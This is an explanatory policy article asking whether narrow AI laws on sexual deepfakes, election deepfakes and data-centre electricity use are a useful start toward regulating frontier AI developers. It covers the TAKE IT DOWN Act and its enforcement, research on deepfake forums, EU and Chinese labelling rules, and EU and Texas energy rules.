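# Are narrow AI laws on deepfakes and data-centre energy a useful start for regulating frontier AI?

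## Narrow AI laws, frontier AI and the disagreement about where to begin

Most laws on artificial intelligence (AI) are narrow, dealing with a single issue such as fake sexual images, misleading campaign videos, biased hiring software or the electricity that data centres use. Far fewer place duties on the companies that build the most capable AI systems, because of what those systems might be able to do. Legislators, researchers and lobbyists disagree about whether passing narrow laws makes it easier to regulate those companies later. Much of the argument concerns the United States, where the states have written AI laws faster than Congress has.

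*Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI, counts over 1,200 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and almost 150 that became law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 bills and 131 laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The two counts probably use different definitions of an AI bill. The primer's main complaint is that the label "AI legislation" is used too loosely. Journalists described both Colorado's 2024 act on biased decision systems and California's 2025 act on catastrophic risk as landmark AI legislation, although the two have almost nothing else in common.

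### The terms

A narrow AI law addresses one use, harm or resource of AI. Examples are a statute that requires a website to remove a fake nude once the person shown complains, and a rule that makes a data-centre operator pay for the extra power it needs. Energy laws of this kind may hardly mention AI. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, writes that data centres are not the main subject of the law on building permits that Congress passed on 1 December 2026, but that power is the biggest obstacle to bringing them online.

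A deepfake is a realistic image, video or voice recording of a real person, made or altered with AI. A well-known example is the 2023 picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat. Legislators have worried more about pornography and elections than about images like that one. According to the primer, nearly all states prohibit sexual deepfakes of people who have not consented, and more than half either ban deceptive AI-made campaign material or require a disclaimer on it.

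A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the largest models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models. "General-purpose" means the same model can draft a school essay, fix a computer program or search that program for weaknesses an attacker could use. Which models count as frontier models changes as more capable ones are released. OpenAI's o1 was a marked advance in mathematics when it came out in 2024, but newer models have long since overtaken it.

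Developers train a model by using software to adjust its internal numbers repeatedly until its outputs fit a very large body of examples. One training run may occupy thousands of chips for months. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer one question in a chat. A single answer takes very little calculation compared with training, but a popular service has to produce enormous numbers of them.

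Compute is the amount of calculation that training or inference takes. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying 3.2 by 1.7. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law applies, and American bills often set it at 10^26 FLOP. If a chip does 10^15 operations a second without pause, ten thousand of them do 10^19 a second and reach that threshold in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

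The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, uses that figure. So did HB 286, a Utah bill that placed its heaviest duties on developers that also earned at least $500 million a year. The Utah bill died in the state senate after the White House wrote to oppose it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A training threshold is practical because a developer can calculate the number before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. But it measures the scale of training, which is only a proxy for how dangerous the model is. It also leaves out many of the tools behind deepfakes, because an image generator that can make a fake nude of a classmate from a photograph may be small enough to run on a home computer.

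Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November 2026 one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, released an outline of a different version with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal act and override weaker ones. So far the main attempts to override state AI laws have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. Preemption matters to the whole debate about first steps because a first step may not lead to further regulation if Congress later cancels it. States wrote most of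 the narrow laws and also the two best-known frontier laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

### What each kind of law takes hold of

Deepfake laws usually apply to a particular image that already exists and that a judge can examine. Someone publishes the image, the person shown complains, and the law binds the publisher or the platform. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, for example, requires platforms to remove sexual deepfakes when notified. California's AI Transparency Act is an exception, since it requires developers of generative models to make it possible to mark and trace what the models produce.

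Energy laws apply to a building, its operator or the utility that supplies it. Under the permitting law that President Trump signed on 3 December 2026, federal regulators will require new data centres to have plans to pay for any increased electricity demand or to build their own supply, as AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* reports. Such a duty depends on the building's load on the grid, so the operator would owe the same payment whether the electricity was used to train a frontier model, answer customers' questions or stream films.

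A frontier law binds the developer, often before the public can use the model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents. The FRONTIER Act would go further by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A takedown notice could not stop internal use, because a model that nobody outside the company can reach has no publisher or platform to receive the notice.

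Lawyers call rules that apply before harm occurs *ex ante* and rules that apply afterwards *ex post*. According to the primer, acting beforehand is most valuable when the harm can't be undone or happens too fast for a remedy to help, but lawmakers then have to guess what will go wrong and may forbid too much. Acting afterwards lets them learn from real cases, but the early victims are harmed in the meantime. Deepfake and frontier laws don't fit neatly into these two categories. A duty to report an incident is *ex post* even when it applies to a frontier developer, and a fake video in the last days of an election may mislead voters before any platform responds.

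Officials also need quite different information in each case. For a takedown complaint, they need to establish who is in the picture, whether that person consented, and how long the platform took to act. For a data centre, they need forecasts of electricity demand and an account of who pays for new lines and power stations. To oversee a frontier developer, they have to judge the quality of the company's own tests, such as tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The company holds most of the information they need to do this.

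### Four meanings of "a useful start"

Given that distance, calling narrow laws a useful start could mean several things, four of which are specific enough to test. A person could accept one of the four and reject the rest.

The most tangible argument for starting with narrow AI laws is that a government that has hired investigators, engineers and lawyers to enforce one may be able to assign them to frontier developers. The test is how much of a frontier inspection an agency could carry out with the staff and legal powers it gained from a takedown law or a data-centre law. If it would need a new team and new authority from the legislature, the earlier law has contributed little more than a point of contact.

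Narrow laws are also challenged in court, and the rulings may settle questions that frontier laws will raise later, such as how far the constitutional protection of speech covers AI output. Federal courts have blocked election-deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because their breadth could deter parody and satire, which the constitution protects. Whether such rulings help or hurt a frontier law depends on their reasoning, particularly whether it would extend to a duty to test a model or publish a safety plan.

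Narrow laws that require reports also create records, which a frontier regulator might learn from. Senator Mark Warner, for example, has introduced a bill that would make data centres disclose their emissions and their energy and water use. Figures like these would help frontier regulation only if they changed a decision about a frontier model, perhaps by revealing a training run that the developer had not declared. Any value to researchers or neighbours would be a separate benefit.

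The political argument for starting with narrow laws is that easy laws make hard ones possible. Legislators gain experience and allies from a modest success and use them for something larger, a strategy known as policy sequencing. But a small law might instead reduce support for a larger one by persuading people that the problem is in hand, an effect known as crowding out. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's act on bias, and Scott Wiener, an architect of California's act on catastrophic risk, both won US House seats in November 2026. Their elections are weak evidence for sequencing. Wiener's act was already a frontier law, so only Rutinel's case starts with a law on a single harm, and his election does not show how he or anyone else will vote on frontier bills.

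Each of these claims also involves a comparison with what legislators could have done instead. A narrow law may leave behind a trained official or a helpful ruling, but the same months of drafting and lobbying might have achieved more if spent on a frontier law, or nothing if that law had no chance of passing. Timing also matters because skills that an agency acquires over ten years are of limited use against a risk that arrives in three.

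### A law's own merit

Deepfake and energy laws can be good laws without being good first steps towards regulating frontier AI. A takedown law that quickly gets a teenager's fake nude off a website has achieved its purpose, even if no agency learns anything from it, no court ruling on it is useful elsewhere, it produces no data and it changes no legislator's vote. The same is true of a rule that keeps the cost of a data centre's power off household bills. If all four claims turned out to be false, that would be no reason to repeal either law. *Mapping AI Policy* in effect takes this view when it tells legislators to expect to pass many AI laws, because the harms are too varied for one act to cover.

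A law can also serve its own purpose while doing nothing for frontier oversight, or even while giving regulators more to oversee. The permitting law of December 2026 offers ratepayers some protection. It also speeds up approval of power lines, pipelines and solar farms, narrows environmental review and limits lawsuits, and the White House has said it will allow more data centres to be built. Some of those data centres will presumably give frontier developers more compute, and the terms that Blum and AP describe include no obligations about what anyone trains with it. Someone who cares mainly about frontier risk could reasonably be alarmed by the law, even though people who care mainly about electricity bills could reasonably count it a success.

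### Three views

Some people want legislatures to start with narrow laws on harms that voters can already see. They argue that such laws can pass now and will build the skills, precedents, evidence and support that frontier regulation needs. Others want to regulate frontier developers directly. They argue that the gravest risks come from the most capable models of a few companies, and that only duties placed on those companies before something goes wrong can address these risks. A third group would rely on existing law and wait. They argue that the rules on fraud, liability and consumer protection already cover much of the misuse of AI, and that new rules should fill gaps that experience has shown.

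In practice, people combine these positions. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's HB 286, told a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026 that states should keep authority over deepfakes, fraud and children's online safety while the federal government takes on catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Under that division, narrow and frontier laws run side by side, and neither is a start on the other. Yet his own bill put frontier duties into state law, and he explained that states have stepped in because Congress has not acted (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The libertarian Cato Institute is close to the view that governments should wait. Its *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* argues that AI disinformation has still not disrupted an election and that a national ban on data centres would be a mistake, but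 also that local communities should decide about data centres, including when they reject them.

### The United States in December 2026

Before the midterm elections of 3 November, Congress was closer to acting on electricity than on frontier risk. In September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on consumers' electricity costs as the only one with a plausible chance of passing before the vote. The permitting law passed in the weeks between the elections and the new Congress, by 249 votes to 176 in the House. Forty-six House Democrats voted for it, but most voted against it, after a fight that "deeply divided Democrats" (Geman, 2026, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*).

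Those Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). They remain short of the 60 senators needed to end a filibuster and well short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto from President Trump, and the election leaves his existing executive measures on AI in place, as Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) notes. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* therefore expects hearings and demands for documents before statutes, and considers bipartisan bills on children's online safety and chip exports the most likely to pass. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, welcomes the likely veto as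 an opportunity for light-touch rules. The FRONTIER Act is still under revision, and Trahan may advance it without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

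## What deepfake laws require and what they have achieved

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a U.S. federal crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI, and required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The criminal ban took effect when President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025, but platforms had a year to prepare for the removal rule. The Act applies to the people who publish the images and the platforms that carry them, but it is not aimed at the companies that make image generators.

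### The crime of publishing

The Act calls a sexual deepfake a "digital forgery", which it defines as an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. This definition excludes cartoons and obvious montages. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish such an image through an online service, or to threaten to do so, but not merely to make one.

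If the forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the person did not consent to its publication, that the person had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting, and that the forgery is not a matter of public concern. They must also prove that the publisher intended to cause psychological, financial or reputational harm, or that publication caused such harm. For a real photograph, instead of proving a lack of consent, they must prove that the publisher knew or should have known that the person could reasonably expect the picture to stay private. Posing for a picture or sending it to a partner does not count as consent to its publication.

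When the person shown is under 18, prosecutors must show that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire, but they don't have to prove harm or a lack of consent. The new crime excludes images that already count as child pornography, presumably because older, harsher laws cover them.

Publishing an image carries a fine, prison or both, with a maximum prison term of two years if the image shows an adult and three years if it shows a minor. Threatening to publish a real image carries the same penalties, while threatening to publish a forgery carries up to 18 months for an image of an adult and 30 months for one of a minor. The court must also order the offender to pay restitution and forfeit any proceeds. The U.S. Congress exempted police work, court filings, medical uses and people who publish images of themselves, among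 others.

### One complaint, from notice to penalty

The removal duty applies to websites, apps and online services that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for what users post. It also applies to any public site that publishes or hosts non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of its business, even if users supply none of them. Email and broadband providers are exempt. Sites that mostly carry material they have chosen themselves, such as a newspaper with a comments section, are also exempt unless they regularly host such images.

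Suppose a student finds a fake nude of herself on a forum. To request its removal, she or someone she authorises sends the forum a written notice with a physical or electronic signature, enough information to find the picture, a short statement that she believes in good faith that it was posted without her consent, and her contact details. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this half of the Act, advises platforms to accept requests from people who have no account, and to number each request so that the victim, the platform and the police can be sure they are discussing the same image.

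If the notice arrives at noon on Monday, the forum has until noon on Wednesday to remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The student doesn't have to report each copy. The FTC suggests hashing, which computes a short code from a file so that software can recognise the file if someone uploads it again. It is less certain how much a copy can differ, for example after cropping, and still count as identical. The law firm Orrick's guide, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), treats the duty to find copies as still unclear.

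If the picture is still up on Wednesday afternoon, she can report the forum to the FTC (2026), which opened a complaints website on 19 May 2026, the day enforcement began. The site also takes complaints about platforms that offer no way to make a request. An unreasonable failure to comply counts as breaking a federal rule against unfair or deceptive practices, which lets the FTC seek up to $53,088 per violation. If a forum ignored a hundred valid requests and a court counted each as one violation, the maximum penalty would be about $5.3 million. But the Act sets no deadline for the FTC to act on a complaint, and it gives the student no right to sue the forum.

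The Act protects a platform from liability for removing a lawful image if it acted in good faith and the circumstances made the image look unlawful. It contains no procedure for the person who posted the image to object. A cautious platform will therefore tend to remove first, and critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, fear that people will send false notices to suppress speech. Cuevas (2026) wrote in *It's Too Soon To Tell* that this did not appear to have happened, but that is weak reassurance because he was writing six days before the removal duty took effect.

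### Other laws on publishers and platforms

American states passed laws against publishers well before Congress did. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites the legal scholar Mary Anne Franks's count that 48 states had some form of law on intimate-image abuse by 2023, though not all of those laws covered fakes. Nearly all states now prohibit sexual deepfakes, but the exact number depends on whether it includes older laws on real images that legislators later amended or that courts might extend to fakes. State rules on election deepfakes usually bind campaigns and others who publish the material.

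England and Wales have gone further than the TAKE IT DOWN Act by making it an offence to create fake intimate images. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a person who intentionally makes such an image of an adult without consent, or asks someone else to make one, can be guilty even if nobody publishes it. The government brought the offence into force in early 2026. Police will rarely learn of an image kept in private, though, unless the maker later shares it or tells someone about it.

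Two bills in Congress would fill other gaps. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible. Congress failed to enact a version in 2024, and the Senate passed a new one in January 2026, but it also needs to pass the House. The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a right over realistic digital copies of their voice and likeness, covering a singer's cloned voice or a fake endorsement as well as pornography. It would require platforms to remove unauthorised copies after notice and make companies liable for products designed primarily to produce them. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* appears to describe this bill. Some senators on the Judiciary Committee raised concerns about free speech but let the bill through, expecting to resolve them before a full Senate vote.

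### Activity on three forums after the House vote

The most detailed evidence on whether the TAKE IT DOWN Act reduced the supply of sexual deepfakes is a preprint by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University. Between 1 November 2024 and 30 September 2025, they collected weekly data from 4chan, an anonymous message board, and from two sites they called Website A and Website B to avoid sending visitors there. On A and B they counted new posts and newly active contributors, meaning people who had posted nothing in the previous two months. On 4chan, where nobody has a lasting identity, they counted posts on a board for sexual requests. They classed 86.1% of a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board as requests for fakes. Most seemed to concern private individuals, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates.

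The researchers took two events in spring 2025 as their turning point. The House passed the Act on 28 April, and MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for deepfake pornography, closed a week later. They used a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without these events. For each deepfake category, they built a weighted blend of other pornographic categories on the same site, choosing the weights so that the blend matched the deepfake category before 28 April. Any later gap between the two was their estimate of the effect.

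They then ran the same procedure on each ordinary category as though it were the deepfake one. If the deepfake gap was more extreme than all these placebo gaps, relative to the earlier fit, it was less likely to be due to chance. The p-value in the table is the share of categories with a result at least as extreme as the deepfake one.

| Site and category | Measure | Average weekly gap | p-value |
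|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes | New posts | +737.1 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | New posts | +102.7 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | New posts | +17.0 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | New posts | −64.8 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | New posts | +3,294.2 | 0.100 |

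The gap in posts equals roughly half of the category's average weekly traffic over the study on Website A, a third on 4chan and a tenth in Website B's "AI-generated" category. The 4chan result looks weak statistically, but 0.100 was the lowest p-value possible with only ten categories to compare. Website A's fakes category received 75,297 posts during the study, more than the 48,734 that an earlier team had counted on MrDeepfakes.

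Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro sometimes write that the Act "caused" these increases, but their design can't show that, as they largely concede when discussing its limits. The vote and the closure came so close together that the method treats them as one event. People who had used MrDeepfakes might have moved to Website A even without the vote. The Act could have led to the closure, but the site's operators blamed a service provider that had cut them off, and nobody has confirmed a link to the Act. The researchers also didn't follow individual users from site to site, so they can't distinguish people who moved from people who were new to deepfakes.

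Other events fell in the same weeks. Activity on Website A began to diverge from the estimate in mid-March, around the deadline for sites to assess their risks from illegal content under Britain's Online Safety Act. When the researchers moved the turning point back to that date, the weekly gap in posts was 762.7, about the same as before. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the vote. Cuevas adds that publicity about the Act may have drawn new users to the forums, and some may have come from CivitAI, a site for sharing image models that had tightened its rules.

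Image generators were also getting better and cheaper, which would increase posts in a category for fakes but not in the comparison categories for ordinary pornography. That growth would appear as an effect of the two events. The Act also covers real images, so it may have affected some comparison categories, such as "Voyeur" and "Upskirt" in Website B's pool. If it discouraged posts there, the blend would have fallen, making the gap for fakes look larger than it was.

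Even so, the results suggest that the new federal crime did not shrink these communities as soon as Congress passed it. They don't show whether the Act increased or reduced the number of sexual deepfakes worldwide. They also don't show whether the removal duty works, because the data end almost eight months before that duty began.

The removal duty may not work well on these sites. Website A had no formal way to request removal, and its registration and hosting records pointed to Belize. 4chan posted instructions for requests under the Act, but posts there disappear within days, often before a request could take effect. Website B seemed to honour removal requests, although as of May 2026 Cuevas had found no procedure for requests under the Act on either A or B. The duty is more likely to help on large commercial platforms, which have lawyers and a lot to lose.

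### Enforcement since May 2026

Shortly before the deadline, the FTC wrote to 15 of those large companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Reddit, TikTok and X, to remind them of the removal duty. On 20 May 2026 it sent warnings to 12 companies that run "nudify" sites, where a customer uploads a photo of a clothed person and receives a fake nude. In its template letter, the FTC (2026) told each company that it seemed to be a covered platform without a removal process and gave it 48 hours to explain how it would comply. The FTC made no formal finding of a violation in the letter.

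In those 12 letters, the FTC stretches the Act further than in the 15. A nudify site makes an image for a customer, who may then publish it elsewhere, so the site is not obviously a forum for users' content or a publisher or host of the results. A court might accept the FTC's view if the site keeps a public gallery. Even then, the site could comply by adding a removal form, and its customers could go on making fake nudes. To act against the tool itself, the FTC would have to use its general power over unfair practices, which the letters also mention.

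By early December the FTC appears not to have sued any platform under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Its nearest case is against Digital Forensics Corporation, an Ohio company that promised to help victims of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images unless the victim pays. In October the FTC (2026) announced that a federal court had temporarily halted the company's activities. According to Money Talks News' *Young Men Were Sextorted*, the FTC alleges that customers lost more than $60 million over three years, and that many paid between $1,499 and $20,000 for services the company often didn't deliver. The case concerns victims of the same kind of abuse, but the FTC relies on older rules on deceptive trade, telemarketing, fake reviews and financial privacy, and could have brought it without the Act.

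Criminal enforcement has gone a little further. Cuevas dates the first conviction involving the Act to April 2026, eleven months after the crime took effect. In June federal authorities seized the domain names CFAKE and SOCFAKE. Prosecutors described this as the first domain seizure under the Act, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* reports that the sites carried hundreds of thousands of fake images and videos, but Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Deepfake Site Taken Down by DOJ DHS* (2026) quotes another official account of only "thousands". Italian police had alerted the Americans, who later shared their evidence with France.

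The seizure took down a large collection at once, whereas removal notices would have taken it down image by image. But its victims were famous women, including heads of state and royalty, while most of the requests on 4chan seemed to concern people unknown outside their own circle. Seizing a domain name also doesn't delete the files or stop the owners from opening another site. MrDeepfakes itself started a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum.

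Letters, seizures and convictions measure how active the authorities are. To judge how well the removal duty works, researchers would need to know how many valid requests platforms receive, how quickly they act and how often the same images return. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish any of this. The FTC recommends that platforms assign a number to each request, which would make these figures easier to compile if platforms did so and someone had the authority to ask for them.

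### Duties on the makers of tools and models

People can send a removal notice only after someone has made and published a fake. Nudify apps had been downloaded 483 million times and had earned over $122 million by April 2026, according to Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). The article was written by a law firm that represents victims, and its figures come from other sources. Some legislators have therefore targeted the companies that supply the tools.

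Minnesota passed a ban on nudification technology in 2026, and xAI, the frontier developer that makes the Grok models, sued to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, agrees that nudify apps are bad but considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. The removal duty had already applied to xAI's corporate relative X as a platform, but the Minnesota law concerns what a model will generate when a user asks.

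From 2 December 2026 the European Union also prohibits AI systems for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers added this ban to the EU AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that also postponed other parts of the Act. The ban matters little to frontier developers unless regulators can use it against general models whose makers took too few precautions, as well as against apps built for the purpose. If they can, a developer would have to test whether users can get such images out of its model, train the model to refuse, filter its output and repeat the tests after each update. Testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge involves a similar cycle, although the testers need different expertise and can't judge the results by looking at an image.

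Other laws allow the image but require its maker to mark it. Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. People who publish deepfakes made with such systems must disclose that the content is artificial, with a lighter duty for art and satire. These rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, though the Omnibus gave providers of generators already on the market more time to meet the marking requirement. Article 50 expressly includes general-purpose AI systems, so it covers products such as ChatGPT and Gemini even when they only write text.

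China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require services that generate content to add a visible or audible label and a hidden one in the file's data. Platforms where the content appears must check for the hidden label. California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026 after a delay, requires large providers to put hidden provenance data in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and supply a free tool that detects the provider's own output. The act does not cover text.

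Marking helps a newsroom or platform that wants to know where a picture came from. It does less for a student depicted in a fake nude, who is humiliated whether or not the file carries a hidden mark. Someone who intends to deceive can try to strip the mark or run a model at home that never adds one. Cuevas notes that people with some technical skill already run models at home, partly to escape the restrictions on commercial products.

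Marking duties give frontier developers some practical work. They must build the mark into their products and keep it working as models change, and under the California act they must require companies that license their systems to preserve it. But the act counts a provider as large only if its system is open to the public and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. A small company with a popular image generator is therefore covered, while a developer that trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and uses it only internally has no duties under the act for that model.

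## What data-centre energy laws require

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. That is equivalent to a constant draw of about 55 gigawatts (GW). The IEA expects the total to reach about 950 TWh in 2030, roughly 3% of world electricity demand. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that consumption by data centres built mainly for AI rose by 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres and 3% for overall electricity demand.

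Even at a global share of 3%, data centres place very large demands on the grid in particular places. A developer can build a data centre faster than a utility can build the power lines and generators to supply it. Developers also tend to ask for a bigger connection than they need at first, then add servers gradually. If a developer never installs the servers, the utility still has to recover the cost of the lines, and some of it may end up on household bills. The IEA doesn't think higher bills are inevitable. Where a region has spare generating capacity, a large, steady customer can even lower prices by sharing the fixed costs.

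Emissions and water use raise similar local concerns. The IEA projects that data-centre emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions that year. Supporters of new reporting rules often cite a Department of Energy projection that large data centres in the United States may consume 16 to 33 billion gallons of water a year by 2028. Legislators have responded with reporting duties, conditions for connecting to the grid, efficiency standards and pauses on building.

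### Reporting

The European Union has required reports from data centres since 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to send figures for the previous calendar year to a European database by 15 May. It applies to data centres whose servers, storage and network equipment together need at least 500 kilowatts (kW) of power, which is small by the standards of AI. Operators report 24 indicators, along with the site's name, owner, location and type.

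| Subject | What the operator reports |
|---|---|
| Size | Installed IT power; total floor area; computer-room floor area |
| Energy | Total consumption; consumption by IT equipment |
| Grid support | Any services that help stabilise the grid; battery capacity offered to the grid |
| Water | Total input; drinking-water input |
| Heat and cooling | Waste heat reused; waste-heat temperature; air-intake temperature; refrigerants; a measure of how warm the local climate is |
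| Renewable energy | Total; amount covered by certificates; amount from purchase contracts; amount generated on site |
| Computing equipment | Server capacity; storage capacity |
| Data traffic | Incoming and outgoing bandwidth; incoming and outgoing traffic |

Four ratios follow from these figures. The best known is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a site uses divided by the energy that reaches its IT equipment. A site that takes in 150 gigawatt-hours and delivers 100 to its IT equipment has a PUE of 1.5. The other 50 go mostly to cooling and electrical losses. The other three ratios cover water use, heat reuse and the share of renewable energy.

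The European Commission and the national government concerned can see the figures for each site but must keep them confidential. The public database gives only totals and averages for each country and for the whole EU. Its top size class starts at 10 megawatts (MW), so an 11 MW site is in the same class as one a hundred times larger. The directive behind the regulation also requires member states to make operators publish information about their own sites, with an exception for trade secrets. In a draft on labelling, the European Commission (2026) proposed grading sites' water use from A to G and printing each site's name, operator and location on the label.

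None of the 24 indicators identifies a customer or a computing job. A company that rents its building to a frontier developer would report the building's electricity use but nothing about the model trained there, though officials might try to infer something about the model from the total.

In the United States, Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced a federal reporting bill in June 2026, and Senator Edward Markey introduced a companion bill. The Senate text of the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* covers any site, or group of connected sites, that has a peak load or rated capacity above 50 MW and houses equipment for training or running AI. Each operator would report every year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on energy, water, pollution, electronic waste, noise and light. The EPA would write the detailed requirements and publish the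 reports, except for confidential commercial information. If an operator sent no report within six months of the due date, the EPA could impose a penalty based on the size of its facilities and the length of the delay.

The bill is much stricter than its 2024 predecessor, which would have made reporting voluntary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). But it sets no dollar amount for the penalty and gives the EPA no extra money. It may get a hearing once Democrats control the House, since Barragán sits on one of the two committees that received it.

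Unlike the EU regulation, the bill makes AI part of the test for which buildings it covers. It would also require operators to report carbon intensity "per task", which comes closer to describing what the computers do. But a small chatbot and a model that could help design a weapon would count equally. The 50 MW threshold also isn't a good guide to frontier training. The ten thousand chips that could reach 10^26 FLOP in 116 days would draw perhaps 15 MW including cooling, so a site could stay outside the bill and still train a model above 10^26 FLOP.

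### Grid connections and who pays

A blackout in 2021 influenced Texas's law on large electricity users. A winter storm that year left millions of Texans without heat, and more than 200 people died. According to O'Donovan, in *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom*, legislators later heard that demand on the state's grid could double in six years and were alarmed enough to draft a rule for cutting off data centres in an emergency. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), known as SB 6, passed the state senate unanimously and took effect on 20 June 2025 (Balch & Bingham, 2025).

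SB 6 applies to new or expanded connections that would bring a single site above 75 MW, unless the state's Public Utility Commission sets a lower threshold. It covers "large load customers" in general, so a steelworks of that size has the same duties as a data centre. Most of these duties concern the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which serves most of the state.

A company that wants to connect a 200 MW data centre in Texas must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and show that it owns, leases or otherwise controls the land. It must also disclose any similar request elsewhere in the state that might lead it to drop or change this one. This matters because developers sometimes ask several utilities for power and build only where they get it first, which makes future demand look larger than it is. The company must then make a financial commitment, such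 as a deposit for each megawatt, and contribute to the utility's cost of connecting the data centre.

In a power shortage, ERCOT can have the utility order a running site to start its backup generators or cut its power use, if those generators can meet at least half the site's demand. ERCOT must first try nearly all the reserves available on the market. Most large sites connected after 2025 must also have equipment that lets the utility reduce their load during forced blackouts. An order to cut power use could interrupt a training run worth many millions of dollars, but ERCOT would issue it because the grid was short of power, regardless of which model was being trained.

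It is harder to decide who pays for power lines that everyone shares. Texas has allocated much of this cost according to demand at the grid's busiest moment in each of four summer months. A data centre that switches to its own generators at those times can avoid much of the charge. SB 6 ordered the Public Utility Commission to review the method and amend its rules by the end of 2026, but didn't specify a replacement.

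Other states have used large-load tariffs, which are prices and contract terms that a utility applies only to very big customers. Ohio's utility regulator approved one for the utility AEP Ohio in July 2025. New data centres above 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, so a company that reserves 100 MW and uses 50 MW pays for 85 MW. The requirement lasts for up to 12 years, including a period for building up their load. This discourages companies from requesting more power than they need and makes households less likely to pay for unused lines.

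Texas may soon have similar requirements. In November 2026, staff at the Public Utility Commission asked for comments on a draft standard contract for large loads, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The contract would set a minimum bill based on the peak demand the customer has reserved. The customer would also pay the full cost of its connection facilities and disclose its energy and water use, and the Commission's staff and ERCOT could audit those disclosures.

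### Efficiency standards

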